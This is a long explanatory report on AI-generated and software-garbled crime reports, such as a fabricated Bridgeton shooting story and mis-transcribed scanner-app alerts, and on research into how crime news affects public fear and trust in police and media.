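# Machine-Fabricated Crime Reports: Effects on Public Fear and Trust in Institutions

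## What counts as a machine-fabricated crime report, and what effects are in question?

A website laid out like a local newspaper reports that a gunman has killed a man outside a shop in a small town. The town's police reply that no such killing took place.

A machine-fabricated crime report is a text, image, video or alert, made wholly or mainly by software, that presents as real a crime that did not happen. An official rebuttal is a public statement by police or another authority that a reported crime did not happen. Some towns, including Bridgeton, New Jersey, have already had to deal with fabricated reports. Such reports may make people afraid of violence that isn't there, and people who find out may stop trusting the local press, the police, or both. Testing for these effects requires defining "fear of crime", because researchers use the term for several different states of mind. It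 also requires a baseline, because the public was misjudging crime long before software could write a news story.

### What the definition takes in

The definition covers machine-fabricated reports regardless of motive. Someone may ask a chatbot for a story in order to deceive, or a site owner may let software fill pages to earn advertising money. Fabrication can also be accidental. Scanner apps are phone apps that turn police and fire radio traffic into written alerts, now usually through AI transcription and summary. If one misreports a call about fireworks as a shooting, the whole neighbourhood gets an alert about a crime that did not happen.

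A false detail about a real crime, such as the wrong name for a suspect, is different from a fabricated crime report. It mostly harms the person wrongly accused, and the police cannot simply deny the story, because most of it is true. If software places a real killing in the wrong town, the report falls between these two categories. For that town's residents, it is as false as if the victim had never existed, so it makes sense to count it as fabricated.

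A human-written hoax can match a machine-written story word for word, and readers seldom know who or what wrote the text. Studies of human-written falsehoods are therefore a fair guide to what people will believe and how they will feel. These studies are of little use for estimating the volume of machine-written reports, because a person has to write each hoax.

Biased coverage of real crime can mislead people even when every report is true. A television station that opens every bulletin with a stabbing may give its viewers a badly wrong picture of their city, and the police cannot rebut the reports because the stabbings took place.

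### Fear, perceived risk and concern

Prieto Curiel and Bishop (2017), in *Modelling the fear of crime*, observed that the phrase "fear of crime" has many meanings and that researchers almost never define it. Strictly, it is an emotional reaction to the prospect of becoming a victim. The polling company Gallup has measured it since 1965 by asking Americans whether there is any area within a mile of home "where you would be afraid to walk alone at night". This measure is crude because the question doesn't mention crime and many people who answer it never walk alone at night. Interviewers for the European Social Survey ask a similar question, about how safe people feel or would feel "walking alone in this area after dark". Tang and Lu (2026), in *Perceived safety in digital information environments*, analysed more than 440,000 answers to it. They call the result perceived safety rather than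 fear, meaning a broader judgement about whether a person can get around without unacceptable threat.

Perceived risk is a person's estimate of how likely they are to become a victim of crime. An interviewer might ask respondents how likely they think it is that someone will burgle their home in the next twelve months. A person can give a high estimate without feeling afraid.

Concern about crime is the belief that crime is a serious or growing problem for society, regardless of one's own risk. Gallup's standard question is whether there is "more crime in the U.S. than there was a year ago, or less", and its interviewers also ask this about the respondent's own area.

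People's answers to these questions differ. In Gallup's *Crime in U.S. Seen as Less Serious for Second Straight Year* (2025), 49% of Americans thought crime had risen nationally, 30% thought it had risen where they lived, and 31% were afraid to walk alone at night near home. In *Perception and Reality*, Lopez and Graham (2026) examined which factors were associated with each answer, using about 7,500 Gallup respondents per question from 2009 to 2021. Neighbourhood characteristics such as poverty helped to explain who was afraid at night, but generally not who thought crime was rising. People who approved of the president had 55% lower odds of saying that national crime was up, but they were not significantly more or less likely to be afraid of walking alone.

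So one story can raise one of these and leave the others unchanged. A report of an invented killing three streets away could make a resident avoid the shop for a week without changing what they think about crime in the country. Someone two thousand miles away who already believes that the cities are falling apart could read the same story and become more convinced of it without being frightened. A researcher who asked only about national crime, or only about walking at night, would miss one of these effects.

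### Trust, as opposed to satisfaction

Institutional trust is the expectation that police, courts, government or news organisations are competent, honest and well-meaning. Even people who have never had to call the police can hold it. Satisfaction with police performance, by contrast, is a judgement of something officers did or failed to do. The Office for National Statistics, which runs the Crime Survey for England and Wales, keeps such measures separate. Luck, reporting for the broadcaster LBC on the survey's data to March 2025, described a record low in victims' satisfaction with how police handled their cases and, separately, a continuing decline in confidence in the criminal justice system.

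Nobody receives police service for an invented killing, so the effect to measure is trust in the police, not satisfaction with their service. A burglary victim who found the officers useless may still fully believe them when they say that nobody was shot. It also helps to know which part of trust is weak. When the local police deny a killing, a resident who thinks them incompetent may suspect that they missed a murder, while one who thinks them dishonest may suspect a cover-up.

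### The gap between perceived and recorded crime

*Americans’ Perceptions Of Crime Are Starting to Reflect Reality* (Asher, 2026) reports that 46% of Americans told Gallup in November 2026 that crime had risen nationally over the past year, the lowest share since 2001.

Crime fell steeply in 2025. The FBI estimates in its *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026) that violent crime fell 9.3% from the year before and property crime fell 12.4%. The murder rate, 4.1 per 100,000 people, equaled the lowest since the bureau began its estimates in 1936. In preliminary counts for the first half of 2026, violent crime was down 10.6% and murder was down 23% from the same months of 2025.

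Police figures leave out crimes that victims never report, so the US government also runs the National Crime Victimization Survey, in which interviewers ask roughly 240,000 people a year what crimes they have suffered. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025* reports that violence other than simple assault fell by 25%, from 9.9 to 7.4 incidents per 1,000 people aged 12 or older, and that property crime fell by 19%. But EconoTimes' *U.S. Serious Violent Victimization Rate Fell 25% in 2025* (2026) reports that the violence rate including simple assault showed no statistically significant change. Asher (2026), in *The National Crime Victimization Survey For 2025 Is Out*, notes that the bureau has redesigned the survey, so the new numbers can't be compared with the older series, and that final estimates will come only in 2027. Still, the police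 data and the survey both show serious violence and property crime falling, a direction that nearly half the country got wrong.

Lopez and Graham calculate that from 2005 to 2024 an average of 69% of Americans said crime was rising, though it fell nearly every year. Fear has also fallen more slowly than crime. Violent victimisation dropped about 70%, from 79.8 incidents per 1,000 people in the 1990s to 23.3 in 2024, while the share of people afraid to walk alone at night went from 43% to 35%. Opinion seems to follow only homicide, and only when homicide changes a lot. This is somewhat relevant to invented killings, since murder gets the most media attention and is apparently the crime people notice.

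Politics also affects how people perceive crime. According to Asher, the share of Republicans who said crime was up fell from 90% to 35% between 2024 and 2026, a period in which the White House changed hands, while the share of Democrats who said so rose from 29% to 45%. Perceptions of local crime also changed quickly. In Gallup (2024), 49% of Americans said there was more crime in their own area, and a year later only 30% did. Real declines in crime may account for some of this, but they can't explain why the two parties moved in opposite directions. Swings this large would hide the effect of any one invented story in a national poll, so detecting it would take an experiment or a survey in the town concerned.

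England and Wales also have a gap between measured crime and what people believe about it. The Office for National Statistics estimates 9.7 million headline crimes against individuals and households in the year to June 2026. That is no significant change on the year before, and it follows a decade of general decline with exceptions such as fraud. In YouGov's *Belief that crime rates are rising applies across all crimes*, between 50% and 85% of adults thought that each of 11 types of crime had increased over ten years. Wired-Gov's *Lawless Britain?* cites a round of the Crime Survey in which 82% of respondents believed that crime had risen, up from 57% ten years earlier. As in the United States, people are more pessimistic about the country than about their own area. In YouGov's trackers, most Britons say crime is rising nationally, but they are split between "rising" and "about the same"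 on local crime.

Not all of this is error. The polls don't define "crime" for respondents, as Asher says of the American ones. A Briton who is thinking of fraud has better grounds for their answer than one who is thinking of crime in general.

### Why most people know crime through reports

*Criminal Victimization, 2024*, from the Bureau of Justice Statistics, estimates that 1.45% of Americans aged 12 or older suffered at least one violent crime that year. The redesigned survey picks up more crime than the version behind that figure, so the true share is probably higher. Even if it were double, 97 people in 100 would have experienced no violent crime that year. At the 2025 national rate, a town of 25,000 people has about one murder a year. Nearly everyone there will learn of it from the news, an app or a neighbour, so one invented killing would double the number of murders residents believe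 happened that year. Yet 22% of Americans told Gallup in 2025 that they worried at least occasionally about being murdered. As Tang and Lu put it, people rarely observe the risk to a population directly. They have to infer it from their own experience and from what others pass on.

Prieto Curiel and Bishop built a mathematical model of how fear spreads from the few victims of crime to everyone else. Each person has an insecurity score *s* between 0 (the area seems safe) and 1 (it seems dangerous). Suffering a crime sets the score to 1, and each week without a crime multiplies it by *ψ*, a number between 0 and 1 that represents memory. When two people talk, the calmer one's score rises by a fraction *ν* of the difference between them, and the more fearful one's falls by a smaller fraction *μ*. In one simulation they set *ν* to 0.9 and *μ* to 0.1, so when someone with a score of 1 talks to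 someone with a score of 0, both end up at 0.9.

Insecurity also depends on how crime is spread across the population. The modellers simulated two populations of 10,000, each with one crime a week. In one, the same person suffered every crime, and in the other, victims were chosen at random. The average insecurity score was 0.12 higher when victims were random.

The modellers left out the media but noted that a much-reported crime could enter the model as an occasional shock to many people's scores. An invented killing would be the same kind of shock. With *ψ* at 0.5, as in the same simulation, a score halves every quiet week, so one story would fade within about a month unless people kept talking about it or another one appeared. The modellers chose these values, which nobody measured in a real town. In the model, fear among non-victims depends on memory and talk, and people can talk about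 a crime that never happened.

### From publication to denial

The harm done by a report of an invented killing depends on several steps. A person or an automated system publishes the report. People see it, and whether they live nearby matters for fear in particular. Some of them believe it. Believers may become more afraid, think their own risk is higher, worry more about crime, or do none of these. Some of those affected then act by staying in, buying a lock, passing the story on or demanding more patrols. When the police deny the story, the denial has to reach the people who saw it and convince them. Only some of the people at each step go on to the next, so a report that hardly anyone sees cannot frighten a town, however convincing it is.

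Real cases won't always follow this sequence. People share stories they don't believe, and some will first hear of the killing when police say it never happened.

False information does not always increase fear. Tang and Lu found that in European countries where experts saw governments spreading more falsehoods online, people felt slightly safer than before, by 0.87 percentage points for a typical increase in falsehoods. The result is shaky because it weakened under stricter statistical tests, and it concerns political propaganda, some of which may exist to hide bad news. Still, it is one reason not to use a country's general level of disinformation as a measure of exposure to invented crimes.

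The denial can reduce trust in two ways. People who still believe the report may decide that the police are lying. People who accept the denial may lose trust in the outlet that ran the story, or develop general scepticism, which is lower belief in all reports, including true ones. Fear may also outlast the denial through the continued influence effect, the tendency of false information to keep shaping people's reasoning after they have heard that it is false.

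Researchers have measured few of these steps for machine-fabricated reports. Most of the evidence comes from real crime news and other kinds of misinformation, so applying it to invented killings is an inference. The inference is safest for the middle steps, because a person who believes in an invented killing is in the same position as a person who has read about a real one. That changes once the police deny the story, and studies of real crime news provide little evidence about what happens next.

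## How do machines come to report crimes that never happened?

Invented crimes reach the public in three main ways. Software makes a mistake that no person catches before publication, someone makes up a killing because lurid stories earn money, or someone makes one up to damage a politician or a group of people. Some cases combine these. The evidence that AI was involved ranges from a publisher's printed notice to a journalist's judgement about a photograph.

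### The Christmas killing in Bridgeton

At Christmas 2023, NewsBreak, a free app that gathers local news from many websites, ran a story about a "Christmas Day Tragedy" in Bridgeton, New Jersey. The headline linked the killing to a rise in small-town gun violence. FOX 29's *AI-generated story about deadly Christmas shooting is fake, South Jersey police warn* quotes the opening, in which a "grim event" ended "joyous celebrations." According to The Star's *US cops say ignore AI-generated story of shooting that never happened*, the article said someone had shot "a local resident" several times, gave an exact location and discussed the politics of gun control. It also mentioned the prosecutors on the case, whom NJ.com reporters could not find.

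Bridgeton's police responded on Facebook on 27 December that the story was "entirely false" and that nothing like it had happened in that area in recent memory. They added that the outlet's AI "writes fiction they have no problem publishing to readers".

The evidence that AI was involved in the Bridgeton story is very strong because the story carried a notice saying so. Al-Sibai, in *Police Say AI-Generated Article About Local Murder Is “Entirely” Made Up*, quotes the notice at the end, which said that AI had assisted with the content, that it "may contain errors" and that readers should check anything critical elsewhere. It is less clear whose AI it was. Techdirt's *Most Downloaded ‘AI’ Powered News App Routinely Makes Up News* traces the error to FindPlace, another website filled with AI text, from which NewsBreak's software had scraped false stories. If so, NewsBreak copied a report of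 an invented killing and showed it to a much larger audience, and neither company seems to have checked it with the Bridgeton police.

"Error" is also a slightly generous word for FindPlace's fake murder in Bridgeton. Techdirt describes FindPlace as a site already caught making up stories under the bylines of writers who did not exist. The company may not have intended to make up this particular murder, but it chose to invent its reporters, so its inaccuracy is not purely accidental.

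A language model writes by predicting which words are likely to come next, and it has no separate way to check whether the events it describes happened. If someone requests a small-town crime story without providing any facts, the model fills in likely details, such as a resident, several shots, a street and a prosecutor's office. The Bridgeton article seems to have come from such a request, though the prompt isn't public.

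*Reuters exposes NewsBreak's Chinese ties and AI-based local news hallucinations* (Kennedy, 2024) quotes the Reuters account, which dates the story's publication to Christmas Eve. That would be before the day the article gave for the killing. The Star dates publication to Monday, Christmas Day. Techdirt reports that NewsBreak took four days to correct the story, so on either date it stayed online for a day or two after the police publicly denied it. Techdirt also counts at least 40 such stories on NewsBreak since 2021. That figure isn't limited to crime, and the period it covers begins before ChatGPT, so this kind of failure is older than the tools people now associate with it.

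### From police radio to a phone alert

Scanner apps go wrong differently because they start from real radio audio. An app transcribes the audio, has a language model summarise the transcript, adds a place and a category, and sends the result to phones in the area. CrimeRadar, the app behind most of the known cases, works roughly like this. The App Store listing *CrimeRadar by TownTalk* describes a service that uses AI to "summarize and map potential incidents". A mistake can enter at any stage, and the later stages tend to build on it.

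Software can produce a false report even when it transcribes every word correctly, because police officers and firefighters rehearse emergencies over the radio, and a rehearsal sounds like an emergency. In July 2026, police in Waco, Texas, were running a training exercise when an app merged radio traffic from their main and back channels and produced a report that an officer had been hurt in a shooting, as a department spokesperson explained in KXXV's *Waco police warn residents about AI-generated crime alerts*. The same problem led to a false fire report in Frederick, Colorado, where an exercise simulating a building fire became an alert about a "commercial blaze" downtown, according to Fire and Safety Journal Americas' *AI-generated alerts in Colorado apps reported inaccurate fire and shooting incidents* (2026).

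Volunteers with radio receivers supply part of this audio, and some of them are unhappy about how the apps use it. In the discussion *CrimeRadar has apologized for the distress caused by false crime alerts*, a Texan volunteer who posts as Enforcer52 complained that the software kept mangling calls from Enforcer52's feeds. A volunteer in Minnesota described almost two hours of Facebook messages after an alert treated a fire drill as real. Another participant had heard that CrimeRadar now blocked police tactical channels everywhere. Waco's false alert came months later and drew on a back channel, but KXXV doesn't name the app, so it's impossible to tell whether CrimeRadar's block failed or a competitor had never introduced one.

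Transcription errors are the easiest to follow. In late 2025 an officer from Bend, Oregon, was at a "Shop with a Cop" event, a holiday tradition in which officers take children to buy toys. Tangermann reports in *AI Is Mangling Police Radio Chatter, Posting It Online as Ridiculous Misinformation* that CrimeRadar's software transcribed the phrase as "shot with a cop", and the app then suggested that someone had shot an officer on duty. The recording is murky, but Athol Daily News found that a human listener can make out the right words.

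On 10 April 2026 the same app reported a shooting at Mount Vernon Elementary, a Missouri school with about 320 pupils. An officer had said "show me out at", which asks the dispatcher to log that the officer has left the car at an address, but the transcript read "shooting at". The Lawrence County Sheriff's Office published the company's explanation and apology, and Audacy's *AI system erroneously sends school shooter message, terrifying parents and kids* reports that the school district activated its emergency plans. Later that month, the police chief in Orange, Massachusetts, radioed for a car to check whether a person was at the town hall. The person's name was transcribed as "shooter", and the chief learned of the "shooter at Town Hall" when the neighbouring police force called to ask about it.

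The AI used by Citizen, another crime-alert app, similarly changed "motor vehicle accident" to "murder vehicle accident", according to 404 Media's *Citizen Is Using AI to Generate Crime Alerts With No Human Review*.

All these mistakes made events sound more violent than they were, but that may be because only the alarming errors get published. If an app had turned a real shooting into a shopping trip, no police department would have put out a warning and no reporter would have written about it. Enforcer52 complains of frequent alerts about leg pain and nosebleeds, which never make the news either. The software may also lean toward violence, since a system set up for police talk could be more likely to produce "shooting" than "show me out". The published cases can't show how often the software errs or in which direction.

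Laura Haas, a computer scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, told Athol Daily News that the apps can be expected to make plenty of errors of all kinds because developers have far less recorded speech than written text to train their models on. Very little of that speech is dispatch radio, which uses codes and has poor sound quality. She expects the apps to improve as recordings accumulate.

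The summary stage also adds false details. "Shot with a cop" does not state that anybody shot an officer, but a step after transcription turned the garbled phrase into a familiar story. After CrimeRadar falsely reported that a local firefighter had been sent to hospital, a spokesperson for Boulder's fire department said the app had misheard the radio, summarised it wrongly and then "also made an assumption". A case from outside the scanner apps isolates this stage, because the input was correct. *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline* (Willison, 2024) records that in December 2024 an Apple feature that condenses phone notifications shortened a BBC headline to "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, the suspect in a real murder, had not shot himself. The error came from a small language model that had too few words to work with.

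Machines can also mislabel calls. In Ground News' *Minnesota man accuses AI crime app of defamation*, a man says that in May 2026 CrimeRadar labeled a routine call to assist an officer as a sex crime. His accusation may end up in court. He also says the entry stayed online for two weeks, which is as long as CrimeRadar displays any incident, so perhaps nobody ever corrected it.

A machine can fabricate a crime report by getting the location wrong. On 9 December 2025, CrimeRadar users in Columbia, Missouri, received an alert that a 17-year-old had been shot downtown at 7:13 a.m. *Columbia Police Department warns of AI dangers following false shooting report* (Moyer, 2025) reports that, according to police, the app had transcribed dispatches from other jurisdictions. KBIA's *AI crime app spreads false report of downtown shooting* adds that the alert attributed the shooting to Randolph, Jackson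 and Perry counties, none of which covers Columbia, and to a "Genevieve County", which doesn't exist in Missouri, although Ste. Genevieve County does. Someone may have shot a teenager in one of those places, but the report of a shooting in Columbia still counts as fabricated.

In Longmont, Colorado, CrimeRadar reported an apartment fire although the recording linked to the alert contained no location. The company told Athol Daily News that it verifies addresses automatically. That presumably catches nonexistent addresses, but it can't detect a false report at a real one.

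The last chance for a person to step in is before the push alert goes out, but often nobody reviews it. Three sources told 404 Media that Citizen's AI was sending first notifications without human review, and that staff added context or removed private details afterwards. "Speed was the name of the game", one of them said. CrimeRadar uses further AI to screen its posts and passes the most sensitive ones, such as those involving children, to human reviewers. After the Mount Vernon alert, the company said it had strengthened its checks on any incident involving schools and firearms. The Orange alert went out eleven days after the sheriff's office published that assurance. A company spokesperson told Athol Daily News that the report of a shooter in a town hall had not met the app's "escalation criteria for high-stakes incidents". The spokesperson seems to have offered this in the app's defence,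 but few incidents seem to have higher stakes, and a rule about schools would not cover a town hall.

CrimeRadar removes a report once enough users have marked it as wrong or a police force has pointed out the mistake, so people have to see a false alert before it is removed. The app has a disclaimer that the text is AI-generated and unofficial, but it appears above the summary, which users see after tapping the alert, according to Fire and Safety Journal Americas. Someone who only glances at the notification may miss the disclaimer, and someone who hears about a falsely reported shooting from a neighbour on Facebook won't see it.

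Some false alerts begin with online posts rather than the radio. Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, buys alerts from an AI service called Samdesk. In autumn 2025, one of these alerts reported an active shooter at a federal building in Boulder. Police there said the AI had scraped an old post from the internet, so the mistake was treating it as current.

The apps also get things right. On 30 July 2026 CrimeRadar summarised a disturbance at a convenience store in Greenfield, Massachusetts, and the police chief confirmed the substance of the summary. A man in a ski mask had shown a bread knife and damaged goods. Only the time was wrong, by exactly three hours, the difference between the east coast and the west. Nobody has published the share of alerts that are false, so a list of bad cases is weak evidence of how often residents are misled.

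CrimeRadar apologised in December 2025 after BBC Verify, the broadcaster's fact-checking team, asked it about a series of false alerts from at least six states. The Shib Daily's *AI Crime App CrimeRadar Sparks Panic With False Alerts, Company Issues Apology* (2025) quotes the company as admitting to "some serious transcription issues". That admission and the publicly available original audio establish AI's role in the CrimeRadar cases. The evidence is weaker for Waco, where it rests on the word of the police, and for Citizen, where it rests on anonymous insiders.

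Some evidence suggests that CrimeRadar and the Bridgeton story came from the same company. Every Android app has a package ID, a permanent label that its developer chooses. NowSecure's *CrimeRadar* lists a package ID for this app that contains the word "newsbreak", and names the developer as Scoopz Inc. Apple's store names the developer as TownTalk. The package ID makes it very likely that NewsBreak, or people who worked for it, built the app, but it doesn't show who owns the app now.

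In the newest case, the police chief of Delmont, Pennsylvania, wrote on 2 December 2026 that Life360, an app families use to track each other's location, was sending residents alerts about robberies, assaults and shots fired. WPXI's *Delmont residents report getting fake crime alerts in Life360 app, police say* (2026) quotes the police as calling the alerts "fictitious". The chief did not know how or why the app was producing them. They look like the output of an AI scanner service, but so far that is a guess.

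### Murders that pay

The owner of the YouTube channel True Crime Case Files invented crimes on purpose, unlike the companies in the cases so far, which wanted true reports or at least did not want false ones. He explained his method to the reporter Henry Larson, in the fullest account that any maker of invented crimes has given.

*The biggest plot twist in a viral 'true crime' story?* (Larson, 2025) describes a man who used ChatGPT to write parodies of Christmas romance films, which he posted with a note saying that AI had made them. He says the most successful got perhaps 20 views. In late 2023 he switched to murder stories and left out the note. He had learned the formula from watching many seasons of *Dateline*, an American crime programme: an affair, a brutal killing and a trial with a surprise in it. By the time his channel closed, it had more than 150 videos and about 100,000 subscribers,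 and he was earning enough to live on.

He concluded that viewers avoid anything with an AI label. His experience is poor evidence for that, since he switched his subject from romance to murder when he dropped the label. But it's easy to see why someone in his position would not go back and test it.

The video that exposed its maker claimed that an estate agent in Littleton, Colorado, had been murdered a decade earlier by his stepson, who was also his secret lover. For about 25 minutes, a stilted synthetic voice narrated over hazy still pictures. Almost two million people had watched it when viewers began asking The Denver Post why the paper had never covered the case. Elizabeth Hernandez, a reporter there, told 404 Media's *A ‘True Crime’ Documentary Series Has Millions of Views* that the video made the murder sound like a big news event, but a search turned up no coverage. She called several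 law enforcement officials, who confirmed that the murder had not happened. According to The Star's *A 'true crime' video about a man’s 'secret affair'* (2024), the channel had by then been producing similar videos for eight months, always with stills and never with news footage. "The motivation for it is money," said Casey Fiesler, who researches technology ethics at the University of Colorado Boulder.

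The maker confessed to using AI. According to Futurism, ChatGPT wrote about half of each script and he wrote the rest, while an image generator made the pictures. The narrator was also synthetic, so machines still produced most of the material.

He defends the channel by arguing that true crime exploits real victims while his stories hurt nobody, and he calls them a "vegan alternative". Charlie Shunick, whose sister was abducted and murdered in 2012, agrees that the genre harms families. But she told Larson that he is no better as long as he pretends the cases are real, because newsrooms and police then spend time on them that missing people need. His argument would work for a channel that admitted its stories were fiction, and he had already tried making AI fiction that was labelled as such.

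YouTube deleted the channel a few days after Larson asked about it. The company said the channel had broken its rules against the sexual exploitation of children, which the maker denies. The use of AI and the lie about the murders played no part in the decision. The maker has since moved the stories to podcasts, and other channels make similar videos.

Shorter fabricated stories circulate on TikTok and Facebook, but the evidence that AI made them is weaker. In 2024 a TikTok account called Dax News posted the story of a man in Livonia, Michigan, who murdered a police officer's daughter because the officer had killed his son in a traffic stop four years earlier. Livonia's police told Forbes that the story was fabricated, and the school at its centre, Livonia High School, doesn't exist. PetaPixel's *Viral ‘Eye for an Eye’ Story on TikTok is AI-Generated* treats both the text and the two photographs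 as AI-generated, chiefly because a reverse image search found no copy of the killer's mugshot more than a few days old. That is good evidence that the picture was new, but weaker evidence about who or what wrote the text. The account is gone, though copies of the post remained after it disappeared. The story was built to provoke comments, which fits a motive of money, but the account's owner, unlike the YouTuber, has not explained why they posted it.

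In February 2026, Detroit police responded to a Facebook post claiming that a drunk driver had killed a 23-year-old officer who had volunteered to help prepare for the Super Bowl. The department said no such officer had ever worked there, according to *Detroit police warn of Facebook post spreading misinformation on fake deceased officer* (FOX 2 Detroit, 2026). The post was full of American football hashtags and sent readers to a link in the comments for the full story, as one would expect from someone who earns money from clicks. The writer put a full stop after every letter of "died", perhaps to get past Facebook's filters. Nothing in the police statement shows whether AI wrote the post, and a person could have typed it in two minutes.

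### What software adds to an old hoax

People were faking local crimes on Facebook without such help. In January 2025 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact looked into posts claiming that a serial killer had shot a police officer and was on the run. The wording was identical in one group after another. The Leeds version placed the killer in Beeston, a district of the city. According to Full Fact's *Facebook warnings about ‘serial killer’ on the run are fake* (2025), the dead officer had the name of a real officer shot in North Carolina the month before, and the killer's face was that of an American murderer who had died in prison.

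A month later, another version said he had killed two policewomen in Middlesbrough. Full Fact's *Posts warning a killer is on the loose are false* (2025) found the same pictures in groups for Bradford, Huddersfield, Exeter, Milton Keynes and Melton Mowbray, with the murders moved to each place. The writer had done little to adapt the text, and the Middlesbrough post warned of a "Dangerous Hispanic Serial Killer", a phrase local people would not use.

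The hoaxers make money once the post has spread, by replacing the warning with an offer of cheap housing or a link to a survey. They often switch off comments so that nobody can point out the trick. Full Fact doesn't suggest that AI was involved, and these hoaxes can be made without it.

Software saves work mainly on long, illustrated stories. It makes little difference to short hoaxes like these posts, which people can already copy and paste with almost no effort. A 25-minute documentary with a narrator, a cast of suspects and a courtroom ending used to need a crew, or at least weeks of somebody's time, but the owner of True Crime Case Files sometimes put out two or three in a week.

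The volume of false reports changes most where no person has to decide anything. A template hoax still requires someone to join the Exeter group and paste in the town's name. CrimeRadar offers radio traffic from all 50 states and writes its alerts whether or not anybody at the company is paying attention to the town. NewsBreak could pick up a story about a murder in Bridgeton without anyone at the company having heard of the place. The same is true of websites that automatically publish AI-written local news. NewsGuard, which rates news sites, had already counted hundreds of them by the end of 2023.

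Language models can make a fabricated crime report more locally specific, but they often get the details wrong. A template has room for a place name and a hashtag, while a language model can add a street, a school and a prosecutor. It can also write a different story for each town, so that searching for the wording no longer turns up the same post about another town, such as Bradford. Local people are well placed to notice the errors. Someone from Livonia knows that there is no Livonia High School, and the houses in the Littleton video did not look like those in Littleton. A stranger sees only that the story is specific, so it is probably more convincing the further away the reader lives.

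Generated photographs deprive fact-checkers of one of their best tools, the reverse image search. Full Fact could identify both of its supposed killers because somebody had stolen real mugshots, and the search led back to the originals. A generated face has no original, so the search finds almost nothing, as happened with the Livonia mugshot. That result is much harder to explain to a frightened reader than a photograph of the same man in an Oklahoma police file.

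### Invention for political ends

People with no political aim can produce crime stories that serve a political purpose. In May 2026 the BBC traced the makers of a number of anti-immigration videos and found them overseas, where their interest in the subject seems to have been largely commercial. The motive doesn't change the message viewers receive, but it affects how the videos can be stopped. A platform can cut off advertising income, which matters to people making videos for money but not to someone trying to win an election. Knowing where the makers live doesn't establish how much of each video software generated.

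A fake image that circulated in February 2025 seemed to show men with axes inside a hospital in Birmingham, England. Such images carry no byline or label. Unless the maker admits to using AI, the only evidence of it is flaws in the image and the absence of any matching event. That evidence is weaker than the label on the Bridgeton story or the YouTuber's confession. The image's political purpose is also an inference, based on what it shows and who shared it.

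The best-documented political case may not be a machine fabrication. In September 2024, two months before the American presidential election, a website posing as a San Francisco television station claimed that Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate, had knocked down a 13-year-old girl with her car in 2011, left her paralysed and driven off. Neither the station nor the accident was real. Microsoft's threat analysts attributed the operation to a Russian group they call Storm-1516, and said the group had paid an actor to play the victim on video. Software may have helped with the website or the text, but the story relied mainly on the actor's performance, so it belongs with the human-made falsehoods unless stronger evidence of automation emerges.

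The forgers posed as a small local newsroom, as in the Bridgeton article. Few people outside San Francisco would have known offhand whether the station existed, and a reader in Ohio had no more reason to doubt it than to doubt a newspaper in New Jersey. Channel3Now, the site that spread a false name for the Southport attacker in 2024, also posed as a small local newsroom, although that crime was real.

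## Does crime news make people more afraid?

People who believe a fabricated report of a killing react as they would to real crime news. Researchers have studied readers of crime news for about fifty years and still disagree about how much it frightens them. Much of the disagreement is about method. Researchers can easily ask people how much news they follow and how afraid they are, but it is hard to find out whether following the news causes the fear.

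### Cultivation theory

In 1968 the communications researcher George Gerbner began a long project on the content of American television and its influence on how viewers see society. The project led to cultivation theory, the idea that people who watch a lot of television gradually come to think the real world resembles the one on the screen. Television contains far more violence than most people's lives do. The same kinds of violence recur from programme to programme, so heavy viewers see them whatever they watch, and over the years they start to think this violence is representative of the world. Gerbner called the result "mean world syndrome".

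To test the theory, a researcher compares heavy television viewers with light viewers of similar age, sex and education. Both groups answer questions whose answers differ between television and official statistics, such as how likely a person is to encounter violence in a given week. If heavy viewers give the television answer more often than light viewers, the result supports the theory.

News coverage is skewed toward the most violent crimes. *How does proximity to crime influence people's perceptions of safety?* (Sanson, 2014) cites a count from Los Angeles, where the LA Times reported 80% of the murders and 2% of the physical and sexual assaults. A reader who relied on the newspaper would overestimate how common murder is relative to assault.

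Criminologists disagree about whom crime coverage affects most. The resonance hypothesis predicts that it most affects people who have experienced crime, because a story about a mugging, for example, confirms what a mugging victim already knows. The substitution hypothesis predicts a stronger effect on people who have never experienced crime, because they have only the coverage to go on. Andersson (2025), in *News Media Use and Crime Perceptions*, lists two other groups that might react most, people who resemble the victims and people who consider themselves easy targets, and notes that tests of all four ideas have given inconsistent results.

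Resonance and substitution lead to different predictions about where reports of invented killings would frighten people most. If substitution is right, it would be in a quiet town that hasn't had a murder in ten years, and if resonance is right, in a neighbourhood with several recent shootings, where one more would also be easier to believe.

### Which comes first, the news or the worry?

Most research on the subject uses surveys that ask people about their media habits and their fear of crime, then checks whether the two go together. *Cable News Source and Fear of Crime* (Mencken, 2025) used an American survey from 2015 and found that people who watched Fox News more often were more afraid of violence from strangers, violence from people they knew, and property crime. Viewers of the national networks' news were also more fearful. The study found no link for CNN, MSNBC, local news, true crime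 programmes or crime drama. *The Impact of Newspaper Reports on Fear of Violent Crime* (Zhu, Krever and Choi, 2018) studied three large newspapers in Hong Kong and found that more sensational reporting went with more fear.

Mencken's pattern is hard to reconcile with cultivation theory in its original form. If violence on screen were enough to frighten people, regular viewers of crime drama should be among the most frightened.

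The Fox News result is also hard to interpret. The channel may frighten its viewers, people who are already frightened may choose it because it covers what worries them, or political outlook may explain both the choice of channel and the fear. Mencken adjusted for other differences between viewers, but only for those the survey asked about. People's viewing choices can also hide an effect. If some people find crime news so upsetting that they stop watching it, a survey will record them as frightened non-viewers, and the news will look harmless.

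Andersson tried to address this by surveying the same people several times. In a Swedish panel, 1,303 people answered all three rounds between March 2020 and spring 2021. They rated statements such as "Sweden today has very big problems with violent crime" and reported which news outlets they used. Andersson scored each person's news use by the politics of the outlets' regular audiences. People who used outlets with more right-wing audiences came to hold gloomier views of violent crime than their earlier answers would have predicted. Earlier views about crime mostly did not predict later news use, but political outlook did.

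This is some evidence that worry about crime doesn't lead people to particular outlets. The effect of the news was small. In the later rounds, a one-standard-deviation change in a person's news diet (a typical difference between two people in the sample) shifted their view by about a tenth of a point or less on a seven-point scale. When Andersson scored outlets by their audiences' cultural conservatism instead of their economic politics, the effect was no longer statistically significant in the third round. Each round also measured news use and opinions in the same questionnaire, so the order of cause and effect isn't fully settled. Andersson didn't examine what the outlets reported, so a right-wing news diet is only a rough measure of how much crime news people saw, although right-wing alternative sites devoted the largest share of their output to violent crime.

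Andersson expected the news to sway people more strongly when it suited their politics. It did not, at least not measurably.

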